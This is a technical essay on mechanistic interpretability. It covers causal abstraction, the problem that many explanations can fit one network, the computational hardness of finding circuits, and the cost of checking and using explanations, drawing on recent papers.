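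David Chalmers replied that a system performs a computation only if it has parts whose causal relations mirror those of the computation. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise, but it does not solve the problem on its own. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible function on each layer is allowed, every procedure for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

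- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The procedure's variables fit into the network in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values some input can produce. Roughly, it holds because the translation can identify each input from its activations and assign the values the procedure would have for that input. It can also turn each intervention into activations that happen to lead to the output the procedure would give.

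The condition about order still excludes some procedures. One that tracks 1,000 moves of the cups one at a time has a chain of 1,000 variables, which doesn't fit into 32 layers. But the condition doesn't limit how hard each step may be. Suppose a network reads a list of friendships and outputs 1 if their number is odd. Someone could propose that the network follows a procedure that computes the size of the smallest cover, stores it, computes it again, and gives the right answer if the two sizes agree and the wrong answer if they differ. The sizes always agree in a normal run, so this procedure computes the right function. If the network meets the other conditions, the theorem implies that it implements this procedure, and therefore solves an NP-hard problem, even though it only counts friendships.

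### Translations that learn the task

Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily three types of translation can be learned. The simplest only chose which units to use, the linear type could also rotate a layer, and the non-linear type was itself a reversible neural network. They trained each translation so that swapping values between inputs would change the network's output as the procedure predicted. They then measured the share of correct predictions on new interventions.

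In one task, a network received four vectors of four numbers each and had to decide whether the first two were equal, whether the last two were equal, and whether these answers agreed. A perceptron with three layers of 16 units did this almost perfectly. Under linear translations, a procedure that makes the two comparisons separately matched the network much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones. Under non-linear translations, it matched nearly perfectly in every layer, so only the linear translations seem to show where the network stores the results of the comparisons. Non-linear translations gave a match above 80% even for a network with random weights, which could not do the task.

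A procedure that copies the first vector and leaves all the comparing to the end stayed near 50% under every type of translation. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that reversible networks could not learn the required interventions, but that is true only for this procedure among those tested on this task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the translation was too small. With 1,000 training examples, it matched over 99% of them, but with 1.28 million, it matched no more than 55%.

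The researchers repeated the test on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. A typical text introduces Juana and Kristi and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to, and the model has to supply "Juana". The proposed procedure picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. With non-linear translations, it perfectly matched untrained models of every size. The largest model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer translation gave a nearly perfect match throughout its training. With linear translations, the match followed the model's performance more closely.

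The theorem doesn't predict the results for untrained models, because they don't solve the task. For the language models, the translations seem to have memorised names. When the test sentences used names absent from training, even a complex translation failed on an untrained model. For the trained model, the match stayed perfect under non-linear translations and fairly high under linear ones. But testing on new inputs doesn't always reveal when a translation is doing the task itself. In the other task, the test vectors were always new, so the translation for the random network had probably learned to compare vectors.

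In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the formula "(p and q) or (q and r)" and another to use "q and (p or r)". The two formulas always give the same answer but involve different intermediate results. Linear translations matched each network's true formula perfectly, and the false one only about 75% and 65% of the time. With non-linear translations, the difference almost disappeared. This is good evidence that non-linear translations can hide which formula a network uses. It is weaker evidence that linear translations reveal it, because the training had put each intermediate result into its own units, where a linear translation was bound to find it.

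### Letting the network do the computing

Aaronson answers the waterfall argument by asking how someone would use a waterfall to choose chess moves. They would have to turn each position into an initial state, let the water fall, and read a move off the final state. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that any efficient method of translating would solve the chess problem by itself, and he conjectures that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't, with similar time and memory requirements. If the conjecture holds, the waterfall has nothing to do with chess, whatever labels an observer attaches to it.

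Complexity theorists face the same difficulty when they define the hardest problems in P. If the translation from one problem to another may take polynomial time, every problem in P translates into practically every other, because the translation can solve the problem itself. Theorists therefore allow only weaker translations, such as those that use memory proportional to $\log n$ for an input of length $n$. Aaronson generalizes from this that two computations can meaningfully be called equivalent only if a model of computation too weak to perform either one can translate between them.

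One can object that Aaronson assumes a reasonable encoding of the waterfall's states, since a suitably chosen encoding could already contain the chess moves. He replies that every computational problem presupposes reasonable encodings. Factoring, for example, would be trivial if whole numbers were written as products of primes. This reply works well for a network's inputs and outputs, because the developers have fixed their format. Nobody has fixed a format for what happens in between, so the researcher has to limit the translation explicitly there.

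Requiring the translation to be tractable is a modest limit, but it is enough to exclude the procedure that finds the smallest cover. If a series of polynomial-size networks for ever longer lists had tractable translations to that procedure, each network and its translation would together compute the size of the smallest cover. By Karp and Lipton's theorem, this is impossible unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The requirement that the attributed computation be feasible therefore needs at least this limit, because otherwise a researcher can move the infeasible part into the translation.

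A tractable translation can still do a tractable computation in the network's place. Aaronson's rule suggests a stricter limit. Let $Z(x)$ be the value of a variable on input $x$, and $h(x)$ the activations of the layer that supposedly holds it. The researcher chooses a class $C$ of functions and requires that

$$Z(x) = \pi(h(x)) \text{ for every } x, \qquad \pi \in C, \qquad Z \notin C.$$

If the translation $\pi$ is too weak to compute the variable from the raw input, the network must have done part of the computation. For example, a translation in $\mathrm{AC}^0$ cannot tell from the raw input whether more than half of the bits are ones, so if it can read the answer off a layer, the network has done some of the counting. A translation with threshold gates can count the bits itself, so the layer could be a mere copy of the input. Interventions also translate values back into activations,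 and that step needs the same limit.

For a single network of fixed size, the researcher can compare amounts of computation instead of classes. The perceptron that compared vectors solved its whole task with three layers, while the main non-linear translation in that experiment had ten layers. A translation that large could probably do the task by itself, so a good match under it is weak evidence about the perceptron.

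### Why linear, and how linear?

In practice, researchers usually allow only linear translations. This limit makes sense because a unit starts by taking a weighted sum of the layer before it, so later layers can easily use information that such a sum extracts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also requires that the linear map not make any vector of activations longer, which prevents a translation from amplifying a faint trace into a clear signal.

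A linear limit is sometimes too loose by Aaronson's standard. If a layer merely copies the input bits, a linear translation can add them up, and comparing the sum with half the number of bits gives the majority. The researcher would then find the answer in a layer that has not computed anything. In other cases the limit is too strict. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. A vector's direction encodes the symbol, and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position. This is easy to decode, but not with a linear map. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

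Sutter and colleagues object that there is no principled way to decide how complex a translation may be. Researchers who trained probes to read information off a network argued about this for years without settling it. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear translations for the Pythia models but admit they cannot justify this formally. Even linear translations sometimes matched the procedure more often than the model solved the task, so they may have learned some of the task too.

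The choice of which class $C$ of translations to allow is only partly arbitrary. There is a principled reason to reject a translation that could compute the variable from the input on its own, but this rules out only the most extreme cases and leaves many possible classes. Aaronson notes that in complexity theory, translations even weaker than those with logarithmic memory almost always suffice, so the exact choice seldom matters. With networks, the choice can reverse the conclusion. Researchers can therefore report how well a procedure matches under translations of several complexities, and give the same figures for an untrained network. If the untrained network matches just as well, the match isn't evidence of anything the trained network learned.

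### Tens of thousands of explanations for exclusive-or

Even with simple translations, many explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough to search exhaustively for explanations.

The researchers used two methods that reflect common practice in interpretability. In the first, they listed all circuits and kept those that computed exclusive-or without errors. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing a threshold that separated its activations into true and false. Each gate had to give the right value for the values of the gates feeding into it. They found 85 circuits with an average of about 536 readings each, 45,543 in total. In the second method, they started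 with two candidate procedures and searched for groups of units that matched them perfectly under interchange interventions. They found matches for both procedures, 159 in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers of networks trained on single logic gates grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 with the other method. No network had exactly one explanation under the circuit method. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

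These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues find that four of 56 formulas for exclusive-or fit one particular network. Two of the four, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", use the same units with some of the true and false labels swapped, and most people would call them one explanation. The other two add a step in the second hidden layer, so they make a different claim about what the units there compute.

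Requiring the attributed computation to be tractable cannot settle which explanation is right, because every candidate consists of a few logic gates applied to two bits. Limiting the complexity of the translation doesn't help much either, since the circuit method already used nothing more complex than a threshold on a single unit. How far this carries over to large language models is an open question, since their tasks constrain them far more than exclusive-or constrains a perceptron. Méloux and colleagues say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

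### Whether one explanation has to win

A pragmatic response is to accept several explanations as long as each lets people predict and control the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard are sympathetic to this view. They point out that researchers can learn how to manipulate the network from any procedure that passes the test of causal abstraction, however strange the translation. They therefore accept that the network implements even the strangely translated procedures, but they don't consider all of these good explanations. They think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs or after further training.

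Explanations that interventions on known inputs cannot distinguish may still predict different outputs for new inputs. The six-unit network fits both the procedure with OR and AND and the earlier interpretation that it counts ones and subtracts twice the excess. For the inputs 2 and 0, if any number other than 0 counts as true, OR is true and AND is false, so the logical procedure predicts 1. The counting interpretation correctly predicts 0, but it fails on 3 and 0, where $h_3$ is no longer zero and the output is 1. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite similar evidence from language models. A model that can tell whether a price lies between two numbers may be asked the same question in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Variables that researchers had located with linear translations helped them predict whether models would handle such changes.

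The stricter response is that a mechanistic explanation should describe what actually happens in the network, so two incompatible explanations cannot both be right. Méloux and colleagues consider several ways to choose between such explanations. Choosing the simplest still left more than one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation. They find it more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's states and causally justify whatever it leaves out, which is related to circuit faithfulness. They also recommend testing explanations against many criteria at once, as Vilas and colleagues propose.

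They concede that even this may leave more than one explanation. Physicists can describe classical mechanics in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian terms, which assume different basic quantities but predict the same results. If two explanations of a network likewise agreed on every input and every intervention, the pragmatist could reasonably say that nothing is left to settle. The candidates for exclusive-or have not met that standard, because Méloux and colleagues tested them only on the four inputs and on interventions built from those inputs. The example of 2 and 0 shows how easily explanations that agree there can disagree elsewhere.

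## How hard it is to find a mechanistic explanation

Méloux and colleagues could list every circuit in their exclusive-or network because it had only six hidden units. In larger networks, how hard it is to find a circuit depends on whether any method is much faster than checking every possible one.

Complexity theorists first studied how hard it is to find explanations that point to the input rather than to the network's parts. In 2020, Pablo Barceló and colleagues compared how hard such problems are for multi-layer perceptrons and for simpler models. One problem was to find the smallest part of an input that settles the output whatever the rest contains, such as the few answers on a loan application that guaranteed a refusal. That same year, Bernardo Subercaseaux, one of those colleagues, listed the corresponding problem for internal circuits as open. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit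 Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) gives the fullest answer so far. It also proves that the input problem is NP-hard even for a perceptron with a single hidden layer.

In their earlier paper, Adolfi and colleagues argue that researchers who can perform any experiment on a network still don't know which of the exponentially many experiments to perform. They were responding to a hope among cognitive scientists that trained networks would be a shortcut to theories of the mind. That hope rested on researchers' ability to record and alter every unit, which seemed enough to extract whatever the network has learned.

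### Requests as computational problems

In this work, the searcher receives a multi-layer perceptron with all its weights, and usually some inputs and a limit on size. The searcher must return a set of units with a specified property or report that none exists. A hardness result for such a task applies whether the searcher is a person, a program or an AI agent.

The six-unit network from the beginning illustrates the properties. Every circuit includes its input and output units, so the only choice is which of the inner units $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ to include.

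A circuit is sufficient if it is faithful to the network when all other units are set to zero. Like faithfulness, sufficiency can be local or global. For the input (0, 1), $h_1$ is enough, but the circuit needs both $h_1$ and $h_2$ to be sufficient for all four inputs.

A sufficient circuit is minimal if removing any one or more of its units makes it insufficient. It is a minimum circuit if the network contains no smaller sufficient circuit. A minimal circuit can be much larger than a minimum one.

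A set of units is necessary if every sufficient circuit contains at least one unit from the set, so that removing the set disables all the sufficient circuits. In the example, $h_2$ is necessary for global sufficiency.

A patched circuit is a set of units that controls the output under activation patching. If these units are given the values they have on another input, the network gives the output for that input. For example, the network outputs 0 for (1, 1), but replacing $h_2$ with its value for (0, 1), which is zero, changes the output to 1. Many researchers prefer patching to setting units to zero, because a unit may never be zero in normal use.

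Local sufficiency can be a very weak property. For the input (1, 1), the circuit whose only inner unit is $h_3$ gives the correct output, 0, even though $h_3$ is always zero.

### How a circuit can hide a clique

To prove that small sufficient circuits are hard to find, Adolfi and colleagues translate the clique problem into a search for a circuit. Suppose someone wants to know whether a group of four people contains three who are all friends with each other. Ann, Ben and Cat are mutual friends, and Cat is also friends with Dan. The translation produces this network:

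| Layer | Units | Output of each unit |
|---|---|---|
| input | one | the input, which is 1 |
| people | Ann, Ben, Cat, Dan | a copy of the input |
| friendships | Ann–Ben, Ann–Cat, Ben–Cat, Cat–Dan | 1 if both friends' units give 1, otherwise 0 |
| output | one | 1 if at least three friendship units give 1, otherwise 0 |

The whole network has ten units and outputs 1. Suppose a researcher wants a sufficient circuit of at most eight units. It must contain the input unit, the output unit and at least three friendship units, which leaves room for at most three people. A friendship unit gives 1 only if the circuit includes both friends. So the circuit needs three friendships among three people, who must all be friends with each other. Here the researcher can use Ann, Ben and Cat.

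If the four people had formed a ring, with each person friends only with their two neighbours, the network would also have had ten units. But any three friendships in the ring involve all four people, so the smallest sufficient circuit would have had nine units. We can therefore tell from the size of the smallest circuit whether the group contains three mutual friends.

In general, a group with $|V|$ people and $|E|$ friendships becomes a network of $|V| + |E| + 2$ units. It contains a sufficient circuit of at most

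$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k + 2$$

units exactly if $k$ of the people are all friends with each other. (Groups with fewer than $k(k-1)/2$ friendships can't contain such a clique, so one can set them aside beforehand.) For 1,000 people with 250,000 friendships, the network has 251,002 units, and looking for a circuit of 57 units amounts to looking for ten mutual friends. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore be a fast method for finding cliques.

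The construction also shows why limiting quantities such as the network's depth and weights doesn't help. However large the group, the network has four layers, one input unit, one output unit and no weight above 1. The largest bias and the size of the requested circuit depend only on $k$. Since finding cliques is W[1]-hard for the parameter $k$, finding small circuits remains hard even when all these quantities are small. Only the width of the layers grows with the group. If width and depth are both small, the network is small enough for a computer to try every circuit.

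### Which requests are hard

Adolfi and colleagues prove similar results for other requests. In the table, "coNP" is the counterpart of NP for questions where a "no" answer has evidence that is quick to check. Every request except those in the last two rows includes a limit on the number of units.

| Request | On given inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| a sufficient circuit | NP-complete | complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
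| a set of units whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| a patched circuit | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| a necessary set of units | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| whether the output survives the removal of any few units | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit (explained below) | polynomial time | open |
| units that respond to a concept | polynomial time | open |

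The difference in the first row comes from the form of the two questions. The local question is whether some small circuit matches the network on a given input, and running a proposed circuit once is enough to confirm a "yes". The global question is whether some small circuit matches the network on *every* input. This combination of "some" and "every" defines the second level of the hierarchy.

The proof for the global question uses logical formulas that are always true. Some remain so after parts are deleted. For example, "It is raining, or it is not raining, or it is Tuesday" is still always true without its last part. For long formulas, deciding whether a given number of parts is enough to keep the formula always true is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. The proof gives each part of the formula its own pair of units in the network, so a small globally sufficient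 circuit corresponds to a short formula that is still always true.

Because the local problem is in NP, a computer can quickly translate it into satisfiability and try SAT solvers on it, which work well on industrial formulas. The global problem has no such quick translation unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

Counting the sufficient circuits is also hard, even in networks with few layers. So a researcher can't easily use a count to tell whether good circuits are so common that a careless search will find one.

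### Five ways of settling for less

Adolfi and colleagues rule out five kinds of approximation for finding the smallest sufficient circuit:

- a circuit that exceeds the minimum by at most a fixed number of units
- a circuit that exceeds it by at most any percentage the researcher chooses, with more computing time for smaller percentages
- a fast method that is wrong on only a small number of networks
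- a fast randomised method that is probably right for each network
- a randomised method that is always right and probably fast

Their 2024 paper uses a padding argument to rule out fast methods that always come within a fixed number of units of the minimum. If a fast method always came within five units, a researcher could make six copies of the relevant part of a network, connect them into one larger network and apply the method to that. The result would have at most five superfluous units, so at least one of the six copies would have none. That copy would give the researcher a minimum circuit for the original network, which no fast method can guarantee if P ≠ NP.

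These results exclude less than the word "inapproximable" suggests. For sufficient circuits, the theorems don't exclude a fast method that always finds a circuit at most twice the smallest possible size, though for necessary and patched circuits they exclude this and every other constant factor. The result on rare errors, like those Hemaspaandra and Williams collected, doesn't exclude a method that fails on one network in a million.

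### What a computer can find quickly

Some searches are easy because a computer can check each unit separately. Suppose a researcher wants units whose value is above some threshold for every picture of a cat in a collection and below it for every other picture. Neuroscientists call cells that respond this way grandmother neurons or gnostic neurons. A computer can find such units by running the network on all the pictures and checking each unit's values. The search stays tractable if the researcher also requires that switching the unit off change the network's behaviour.

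Other requests are easy when the researcher limits them to a small region. To check whether the output stays the same no matter which units are removed from a region of 20, a computer can try all of the roughly one million subsets. Doing this for every input of a network with ten binary inputs takes about a billion runs. The size of the rest of the network affects only how long each run takes.

For sufficient circuits, Adolfi and colleagues propose the weaker goal of finding a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a sufficient circuit with at least one known "breaking point", a unit whose removal makes the circuit fail. The other units may or may not be needed.

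A computer can find such a circuit with a binary search. It puts the units in some order and considers the sequence of networks produced by removing them one at a time. The sequence runs from the full network, which works, to the empty one, which must fail for the method to apply. The computer tests the network halfway along. If that network works, the computer continues with the second half of the sequence, and otherwise with the first half. It repeats this until it finds two neighbouring networks, one that works and one that fails. The unit that distinguishes them is the breaking point. For a million units this takes about 20 tests.

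The circuit this method finds depends heavily on the order in which it removes units. In the six-unit network with input (0, 1), if the computer removes $h_3$, then $h_2$, then $h_1$, the network fails only at the last step, and the method returns a circuit with $h_1$ as its only inner unit. If the computer removes $h_1$ first, the network fails immediately, and the method returns all three inner units with $h_1$ as the breaking point. Both circuits are quasi-minimal, but the second includes two units that do nothing for this input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using weights and gradients to choose an order likely to produce smaller circuits.

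### Why automated discovery succeeds and misleads

In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues published an influential method for discovering circuits automatically. It goes through a model's components and removes each one if doing so changes the behaviour only slightly. The method runs in polynomial time, so Adolfi and colleagues infer that it is unlikely to solve the problems they prove hard. They think it often gives interesting results because it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which resemble the ideal ones in some respects.

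Adolfi and colleagues use the same idea to explain three common complaints about such methods. The circuits often fail on inputs outside the test data, they contain superfluous parts, and they vary a lot with the task and the settings of the analysis. The failures outside the test data are examples of interpretability illusions, where a simplified version of a model seems faithful on the data at hand but generalises differently from the model itself. Adolfi and colleagues think these illusions arise partly because global circuits are harder to find than local ones.

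Their explanation is plausible for superfluous parts but less convincing for the illusions. The six-unit network has only eight possible sets of inner units, so finding a global circuit is trivial. But a researcher who tests only three of the four inputs can still choose the wrong circuit, even if P equals NP. Hardness does explain why a researcher with a large network can't fix the problem by demanding a minimum circuit for all inputs.

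Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example that makes the problem of superfluous parts more precise. A network has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for exclusive-or. The network combines all six components with exclusive-or, and since equal values cancel out, the result is always $x_2$. Many subsets of the components give the same result, but with different guarantees:

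| Circuit | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| all six components | at least one component is indispensable (quasi-minimal) |
| $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | no single component can go (locally minimal) |
| $v_2, v_4$ | no component or group of components can go (subset-minimal) |
| $v_1$ | no smaller circuit exists (cardinally minimal) |

A search that removes one component at a time can get stuck at $v_1, v_2, v_3$. Removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both does not. Someone interpreting this circuit would look for the role of $x_1$ in the behaviour, even though $x_1$ has none.

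### Circuits with proofs

Hadad and colleagues point out that such traps disappear if the test of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Removing components one at a time then always produces a subset-minimal circuit. Ordinary tests aren't monotonic. In the six-unit network with input (1, 1), the circuit with only $h_3$ is sufficient, but adding $h_1$ changes its output to 1.

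They prove that a stricter test is monotonic under certain conditions. The circuit has to match the network on every input in a continuous region, even when the removed components are set to any of the values they take on inputs from a region at least as large. One condition is that the network must be able to produce any combination of component values taken from different inputs. A plain feedforward network normally doesn't satisfy this exactly, because the values in one layer determine those in the next. So the theorem shows what kind of test to aim for, but it doesn't guarantee monotonicity for networks in use.

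Hadad and colleagues also compared two versions of circuit discovery. The ordinary version tests each candidate circuit on a few sample images. The other accepts a candidate only after a proof that its output stays close to the network's throughout a small region around each image. They used four small vision networks, with about 100 sets of three images for each. The components were single units in the digit network and, in the other three, filters, which detect a visual pattern anywhere in the image. The table gives averages.

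| Images | Components | Circuit from samples | Held throughout the region | Circuit with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runways | 8 | 5.8 components, 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 components, 3 min |
| handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 components, 0.3 s | 19.2% | 15.8 components, 10 min |
| traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 components, 0.1 s | 27.6% | 29.6 components, 17 min |
| everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 components, 0.2 s | 46.5% | 19.2 components, 50 min |

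Most of the circuits found from samples failed when the images changed slightly. The circuits proven to withstand such changes were only a little larger, but the proofs took thousands of times as long. They also cover only slight changes to three images, so even these circuits are far from globally faithful. The networks are also tiny compared with a language model. The runway network has only 256 possible circuits, so a computer could try them all. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification techniques are too limited for state-of-the-art models.

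Their most relevant contribution here is a way to prove that no smaller circuit exists. If removing a set of components breaks the network, and the test is monotonic, every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from that set. Suppose a researcher finds that removing $a$ breaks the network, as does removing $b$ and $c$ together or $c$ and $d$ together. A faithful circuit must then contain $a$ and at least one other component. If the circuit made of $a$ and $c$ is faithful, the researcher has found a minimum circuit without trying all the others.

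Finding the smallest collection that includes something from every such set is itself NP-complete, but good programs often solve it quickly. Hadad and colleagues applied the method to 50 images of digits, using only sets of up to three units. This gave a lower bound on circuit size, and some of the circuits they had found by simple removal matched it.

In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studies the related problem of deciding which of a system's inputs can be dropped. Dropping an input requires a proof that no permitted case depends on it, while keeping every input requires no argument. If a logic circuit defines the system, deciding whether a particular input can be dropped is coNP-complete, even when the system has only two possible decisions.

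In one of Simas's examples, a classifier recognises digits from 16 image blocks, each of which can take four values. Eleven blocks are enough to reproduce its decisions on 510 held-out inputs, but fifteen are needed to reproduce them on all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs. Simas could establish this without checking every input because the classifier is a decision tree, and each of its branches covers a range of inputs. The example concerns inputs rather than internal units, but it shows how much smaller an explanation can look when the data leave out most of the cases. It also shows that a question that is hard in general can be easy for a system with a helpful structure.

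### Are trained networks easier?

The main objection to the hardness results is that they concern the worst case, and training does not normally produce networks that encode puzzles about friendships. Adolfi and colleagues reply that researchers know too little about typical networks to analyse the average case, so they should begin with what is possible without further assumptions. They add that experiments suggest worst-case analysis gives a lower bound on real-world complexity. That claim is too strong, because a worst-case result is a lower bound only for the hardest networks, and disappointing experimental results may have other causes, such as poor test data.

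Trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find. For example, if many circuits produce the same behaviour, a heuristic is more likely to find one. But Adolfi and colleagues point out that each of these circuits is then a competing explanation, so finding one is easier but less informative. They consider it possible in principle that real networks have a structure that makes the search easier, but think the evidence so far is against it.

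More recent evidence is somewhat more encouraging. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, tested three methods of finding circuits on 17 small transformers whose correct circuits were known. Two estimate how much each connection affects the output, which requires running the model forwards and backwards. The third, their own CircuitLasso, records the components' values in ordinary forward passes and predicts each component from earlier ones with a linear formula. A penalty sets most of the formula's coefficients to zero, and the connections with nonzero coefficients form the circuit. On average, CircuitLasso took 16 seconds to find a circuit, and its circuits differed from the correct ones by 3.16 connections. The more accurate of the other two methods took 49 seconds, and its circuits differed by 2.98 connections.

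All three methods are fast heuristics that came close to the right circuit. But researchers had built the transformers around known circuits, so these models may be easier to analyse than ones not designed to be interpretable.

Yin and colleagues also used CircuitLasso on larger models, with features from sparse autoencoders as the components. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that re-expresses the values in a layer as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features are often easier to interpret than single units. For Gemma-2-9B, a language model with nine billion weights, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to select the features relevant to predicting a person's profession from a biography, while a method based on interventions took 908 seconds. This task involved only one layer, so it was not a search for a complete circuit.

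CircuitLasso is so fast partly because it only has to find the best linear formula with a penalty. That problem is tractable, but solving it doesn't require the resulting circuit to reproduce the model's behaviour. Yin and colleagues say that methods that optimise faithfulness directly offer guarantees that CircuitLasso does not. They also warn against treating its coefficients as exact causal effects.

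Another objection is that the theorems concern single units in perceptrons, whereas researchers often search for circuits of larger components, such as whole attention heads. Adolfi and colleagues answer that transformers contain perceptrons, so searching a transformer's single units is at least as hard as searching a perceptron's. The theorems don't apply directly to larger components, and there are fewer of these to search. But a model with 150 components still has $2^{150}$ subsets, or about $10^{45}$, so researchers need a method other than trying them all.

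The networks in many of the proofs also output only 0 or 1, while language models output probabilities. Researchers usually accept a circuit whose outputs are close to the model's. This tolerance makes no difference for the network that hides a clique, because an output within, for example, 0.4 of the right one must be exactly right. It might help with networks whose outputs vary continuously. Adolfi and colleagues note that continuity makes some hard problems easy but not others, and they leave open the effect of approximate outputs.

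### What a hard search does to a claim

An explanation can be true even if it was hard to find. Whether a circuit is sufficient depends on the network, not on how long the researcher searched, just as 83 times 97 is 8,051 however someone found those factors. The hardness results do affect claims that compare the circuit with others the researcher hasn't examined.

"This is the smallest circuit" is such a claim, because it denies that any smaller set of units would work. A researcher who removed components one at a time has tested only a tiny fraction of those sets. The claim may be true, but the search provides little evidence for it unless the researcher can give a lower bound on the circuit's size, as Hadad and colleagues did for some of their digit circuits. "These are the units responsible for the behaviour" has the same weakness if it implies that no other circuit would work. By contrast,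 "this circuit reproduces the behaviour on these inputs, and it fails without this unit" describes a quasi-minimal circuit, which researchers can find even in large networks.

One could therefore require researchers to seek only the kinds of explanation that a known method can find. The case for this is strongest when people need explanations regularly. A developer who wants to explain every new model before releasing it needs a method that works each time and finishes before the release date. If the official goal is a minimum circuit, the developer will in practice use a heuristic, and readers may mistake its output for a minimum circuit.

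The requirement makes sense for methods and research goals, but it is much too strict as a condition for accepting an individual explanation. Mathematicians accept proofs that no general method would have found. Similarly, a researcher who discovers a globally faithful circuit through luck, insight or years of work has explained as much as one who finds the same circuit with a fast program.

A researcher can sometimes explain a network's behaviour completely without knowing how many units its smallest circuit contains. The network that hides a clique outputs 1 if its input is 1 and 0 if its input is 0. Anyone who reads the weights can see that it copies its input through many redundant paths, and can predict its output in every case. For other networks, such as the one that checks 43,000 3-SAT conditions, even a description of what the network computes can be infeasible to find.

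## How hard it is to check and use an explanation

The trace of a forward pass is easy to get and check, but a reader learns very little from it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls it the "straightforward explanation" and points out that it is even a formal proof that the network gives the output $y$ for the input $x$.

They still consider it a poor explanation because they want an explanation to compress what it explains, so that a reader can predict many outputs from a short account. Compression alone isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the document it contains but no easier to understand.

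Many researchers therefore want an explanation to take less work to use than the network. How much work is acceptable depends on who uses the explanation and what they want to know.

### Whose time counts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a standard from Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins, who study how models explain things in neuroscience. The standard is that an explanation should be "runnable", meaning detailed enough that a programmer could turn it into a working program. A runnable explanation is easier to use because the user can change something in it and observe the effect instead of working out the consequences by hand. But a neural network is runnable too, so the explanation also has to be simpler than the network or have parts the user understands.

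Zachary Lipton's idea of simulatability, from his paper *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is stricter. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from its input and parameters in a reasonable time. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person could do this for the six-unit network in about a minute and a half. Processing a single token with a 70-billion-weight model would take about 22,000 years. A simple design doesn't guarantee simulatability, since a decision tree with a million branches is also too large for a person to work through.

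A computer can use much longer explanations than a person can. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, finding an explanation that humans can understand is a significantly harder goal than finding any explanation at all. The Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants explanations mainly as input for other programs, such as one that flags when a model produces a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason.

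An AI model could also read a very long explanation for a person and answer questions about it in ordinary language. The person then has to decide whether to believe the answers. If an answer comes with a proof that a simple program can check, they don't need to trust the AI, just as mathematicians can rely on Lean to check a proof they haven't understood. A summary in plain English can't be checked this way.

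### What a guarantee costs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) measures how much computer time it takes to use an explanation. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had a single layer, with attention but no perceptron. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could run the networks on all of them, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

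The weights showed that the networks do the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying the numbers they attend to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove that each network has at least a certain accuracy. Every proof combines a general theorem with a calculation. The theorem states that the calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this design, and the researchers then carry out the calculation on a particular network's weights. They tried 102 strategies, including these:

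| Strategy | Estimated operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| run the network on every input | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ | 99.92% |
| check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| also assume the worst about numbers well below the largest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| the same, without a trick for adding up effects | 2 million | 34.9% |

Checking inputs with at most three different numbers is enough because attention produces a weighted average. Roughly speaking, if a network is right about inputs such as (5, 5, 60, 13) and (20, 20, 60, 13), it must also be right about the mixture (5, 20, 60, 13). The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, but the computation this proof requires grows only with the square of the length.

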